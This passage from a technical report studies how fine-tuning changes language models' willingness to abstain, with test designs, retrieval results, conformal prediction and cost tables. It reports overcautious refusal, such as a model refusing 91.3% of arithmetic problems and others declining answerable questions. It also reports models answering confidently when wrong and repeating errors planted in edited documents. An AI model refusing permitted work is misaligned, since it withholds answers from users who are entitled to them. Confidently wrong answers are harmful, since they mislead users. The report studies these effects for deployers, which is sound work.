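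The two methods differed most on mathematics. After training on CRAG's factual questions, Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The model trained with the three-valued reward refused 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on CRAG also cut GSM8K accuracy, from 83.0% to 16.3%, presumably because training on short factual answers made the model stop working through the problems. If the same happened to the R-Tuning model, many of its refusals were on problems it could no longer solve.

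*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested the stated confidence of two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the answers agreed, and calculated the model's usual accuracy at that level of agreement. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to give its most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence.

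On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 57 points on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, with no significant change in accuracy. Confidence also improved on medical and legal questions, but by less. This training transferred better than R-Tuning's training on refusals, even though both methods are supervised, possibly because Steyvers and colleagues' labels vary by degree, so similar questions get similar confidence levels instead of opposite replies.

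The skill transferred less well between different ways of expressing confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models two questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to state percentages didn't reliably improve its choices on this task, or vice versa. Training on both together produced broader gains. A model that has learned to state accurate percentages may therefore still fail to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low, unless its training also covers that decision.

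## What should someone deploying a specialized model do?

A team that fine-tunes a model should ask the original and fine-tuned versions the same questions and compare how often each abstains. The case for this is strong, because fine-tuned models in experiments have lost anywhere from none to all of their willingness to abstain, and there is no record of failed products from which a team could estimate its own risk. The team should also use fine-tuning to teach the task and keep facts that change in documents the model can consult. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Prompts, explicit "cannot answer" options and confidence cut-offs can also help, but the team has to test them on the fine-tuned model.

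### Testing before and after

Task accuracy can rise while abstention disappears. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents, using 2,000 examples. These are the results on MuSiQue:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| Trained only on answers | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% |
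| "I don't know" on a random 20% of examples | 23.0% | 75.8% | 1.2% |
| "I don't know" on 20%, all with insufficient documents | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% |

A team that looked only at right answers would choose the model that never abstains. Joren and colleagues picked their best checkpoint that way. Adding "I don't know" examples to their training data barely helped, but they trained for at most 250 updates, which may have been too few for the model to learn when to abstain. Zhou and colleagues' model abstained on 69% of unanswerable questions after training on data with only 12% abstentions. Including such examples can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to abstain.

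The test needs four kinds of question, none of them used in training.

| Kind | How to obtain it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Questions the model gets right in repeated attempts | False abstention |
| Unknown | Real questions it gets wrong in repeated attempts | Guessing at missing facts |
| Unanswerable | Questions with a necessary detail removed or a false premise added | Noticing a flawed question |
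| Near-domain | Questions worded like the training data, about things absent from it | Spread of the trained answering style |

The team should sort the known and unknown questions again after fine-tuning.

*DeclineCraft* describes a way to write near-domain questions that any organization could adapt if its documents have dates. A language model writes a short scenario from older pages about Minecraft, finds a related page created after a cut-off date, and asks about a fact that appears only there. Another model checks that the older pages don't contain the answer. Questions with words such as "new" or "recently" are dropped because they hint that the answer is missing from the older pages. A bank could write similar questions about a product it launched last month. The scenarios matter because all ten models tested without them abstained more often.

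The team also has to decide what counts as abstaining. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item isn't recognized in the game and so gives 0 points. The armor exists, but it is newer than the documents the model had. *DeclineCraft* classifies this reply as a premise denial, and such denials made up 32.4% of replies to its unanswerable questions when models had no documents. Under the judge instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), pointing out problems in the question counts as abstaining, so a judge following them might count this reply as an abstention. Denials should be labeled separately from abstentions, because a customer told that a real product doesn't exist has received a wrong answer.

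About 300 questions of each kind are enough to detect a ten-point drop. Both versions answer the same questions, so the uncertainty comes only from questions on which the decision changes. If $s$ is the share that change in either direction and $d$ is the drop, the number needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,s}{d^2}$$

If fine-tuning makes the model stop abstaining on 15% of questions and start abstaining on 5%, then 20% of its decisions change and its abstention rate falls by 10 percentage points. A test needs 157 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of decisions change and the net drop is the same, it needs 314. Both runs, before and after fine-tuning, should use the prompt, documents and reasoning setting that customers will get.

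### Keeping facts in documents

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, teaching a model new facts by changing its weights produced the most complete losses of abstention. Retrieval instead searches a collection of documents for each question and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

*DeclineCraft* measured the effect on 27 general models, 13 of them run both with and without reasoning. The table gives averages.

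| Method | Abstained when the answer was unavailable | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The further searches lowered abstention by ten points and barely improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, which asked models whether the passages were sufficient to answer. Rewriting the search query and reordering the results also lowered abstention in all 12 models tested. One simple search is therefore a sensible starting point.

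Joren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, giving the models documents cut abstention from 84.1% to 52% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% in Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the documents contained enough information for 77.4% of those questions, so a perfect model would also have abstained much less. More worryingly, when the documents were insufficient in a small hand-labelled set, Gemini abstained on 50.0% of questions and answered 40.4% wrongly.

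Retrieval also makes the system depend on the quality of its documents. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave passages to three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Either the passages lacked the answer, or one had been edited to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. Told to abstain if the information was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error. Comparing each answer with what the model said without documents cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also eliminated many right answers.

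The choice of starting model can matter as much as the search method. With one search, abstention in *DeclineCraft* ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also declined about a fifth of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B reached 83.3% while attempting 95.7% of the answerable questions, though it was used to check the benchmark's questions. Neither model size nor release date predicted the result.

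The advice to supply facts in documents rather than through fine-tuning rests on comparing different studies, because none of these experiments tried both methods on the same model with the same facts. Supplying documents also doesn't preserve abstention if a team fine-tunes the model only on answers. Joren and colleagues gave their Mistral model documents for every question, and it still stopped abstaining.

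### Prompts and an explicit option

The easiest control to add is a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. It can list when to abstain, such as when a detail is missing, the model can't confirm a premise, or the documents don't contain the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a prompt raised recall without much loss of precision. It may also help to include a warning that products or rules can be newer than the model's knowledge, which the *DeclineCraft* prompt lacked.

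A prompt can also make a model abstain too often. When *DeclineCraft* used another benchmark's prompt, which told models to answer only from the supplied text, the models declined many answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that several models abstained needlessly, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking at a rate of 12%. All this evidence comes from general models, so a prompt may have less effect on a model that has learned never to abstain.

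Someone deploying a system with fixed choices can include "cannot answer" among them. *Knowing When to Abstain* introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark that adds an "abstain" option to medical exam questions. Some versions of the questions also lack the fact most needed to answer them, which GPT-4.1-mini removed. Annotators judged abstaining appropriate for 38 of 49 such questions, but the Qwen models under review abstained on only five of those 38. This may be partly because the models were told that one option was correct and asked to do their best to select it.

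MedAbstain also allows a rough comparison between a medical model, Google's MedGemma 4B, and the general Gemma 3 4B. When the key fact was missing, MedGemma abstained less often than Gemma in all eight comparisons. But Gemma never abstained on more than 4.4% of questions, so there was little room for MedGemma to abstain less.

Worked examples in the prompt sometimes lower abstention. The next table covers questions from AMBOSS, a medical question bank, answered without step-by-step reasoning.

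| Model | Complete questions: no examples → four examples | Key fact removed: no examples → four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% → 2.6% | 31.4% → 15.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% → 6.0% | 10.6% → 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% → 13.9% | 45.4% → 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.3% → 9.9% | 21.1% → 28.0% |

A team that puts examples in its prompt should include some in which "abstain" is the right answer. For complete questions, the examples never included such a case, and all four models abstained less with examples than without. For questions with a fact removed, "abstain" was the right answer in about a quarter of the example pool, and the four models' abstention rates moved closer together, to between 15% and 29%. The paper calls the overall effect of examples negligible, probably because the increases and decreases cancel out. Qwen3-14B's large fall should be read with some caution, because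 examples raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 54.9% even when it had no option to abstain. Without examples, it may often have failed to follow the format.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. MedAbstain uses a target of 90% and sets aside 30% of its questions for calibration, which is 300 of the 1,000 from AMBOSS. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

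1. For each calibration question, compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort the 300 scores and take the 271st smallest as the threshold, since 90% of 301, rounded up, is 271. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15.
4. Answer if exactly one option remains, and otherwise hand the question to a person.

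If the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, two remain and the question goes to a person. The deployer chooses whether to send such questions to a person, and MedAbstain only measures the size of the sets. The 90% guarantee holds because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the ranking, and 271 of those places fall within the threshold.

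Even if 90% of the sets contain the right answer, fewer than 90% of the system's answers may be right. Suppose the system answers 500 of 1,000 questions, gets 100 of those wrong, and hands over a set that includes the right option for each of the other 500. Counting each answer as a set of one, 90% of the sets contain the right answer, but a fifth of the answers are wrong. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers a system gives, which is what most deployers want. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim. According to that paper, free-text answers are hard for the standard method because a right answer can take many forms.

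The method can also send a lot of work to people. On the medical test MedQA, the average set had 1.9 options for GPT-4.1 and 2.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MedAbstain found that an "abstain" option makes models more uncertain, but this is partly because sets can grow when there is one more option to include. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini's sets on MedQA went from exactly five options to exactly six.

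Joren and colleagues tried another way to control abstention without changing the model's weights. Their system combined the model's confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, and abstained when the combined score was low. This raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the system answered. Abstaining whenever the documents were insufficient would have been too strict, because large models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly.

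### Setting the threshold again

A threshold is valid only for the model that produced the calibration scores. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a wrong option and 0.30 to the right one. With a cut-off of 0.15, both options stay in the set and the question goes to a person. If fine-tuning shifts the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.08, only the wrong option stays, and the system gives that answer without human review. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model's top choice was wrong both times.

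*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) measured this effect in models of up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a series of tasks. In Llama-3 8B, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three points of where it started. Mixing old training examples into the new data preserved accuracy much better than it preserved this share.

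Recomputing the threshold for each task on 200 held-out examples restored most of the lost coverage. On the hardest series of tasks, it cut Llama-3 8B's coverage loss from 33.1 points to 1.8, compared with 5.6 for a single threshold across all tasks. The evidence is strong for multiple-choice and classification tasks but only suggestive for free text. Recalibration may restore the coverage guarantee by making the prediction sets larger, which would leave more questions for people to handle.

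New kinds of questions can make conformal prediction less reliable even if the model stays the same. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new question, which made the prediction sets more reliable on a broad multiple-choice test.

### What a fall in abstention costs

Suppose a company receives 10,000 queries, of which 1,500 are outside the model's knowledge, and every guess the model makes on those is wrong. If a wrong answer costs $50 and a handover to a person costs $5, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

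| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside queries handed over | 1,200 | 450 | 1,275 |
| Outside queries answered wrongly | 300 | 1,050 | 225 |
| Other queries handed over | 500 | 100 | 3,995 |
| Other queries answered wrongly | 400 | 300 | 161 |
| Right answers | 7,600 | 8,100 | 4,344 |
| Total cost | $43,500 | $70,250 | $45,650 |

Fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy from 89% to 95% on the 8,500 queries within its knowledge, but the total cost rises by 61%. A test made up only of those queries would show the improvement and miss the added cost. The fine-tuned model is cheaper than the original only if a wrong answer costs less than about 1.8 times as much as a handover.

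The last column shows the results if a repair makes the model decline 85% of outside queries and 47% of the others, roughly the rates HCNR produced in Shi and colleagues' tests. The repaired model gives far fewer right answers than the unrepaired one but still costs much less at these prices. If a wrong answer cost $20, the totals would be $22,500 before fine-tuning, $29,750 after it and $34,070 after the repair, so the repair would no longer be worth making.
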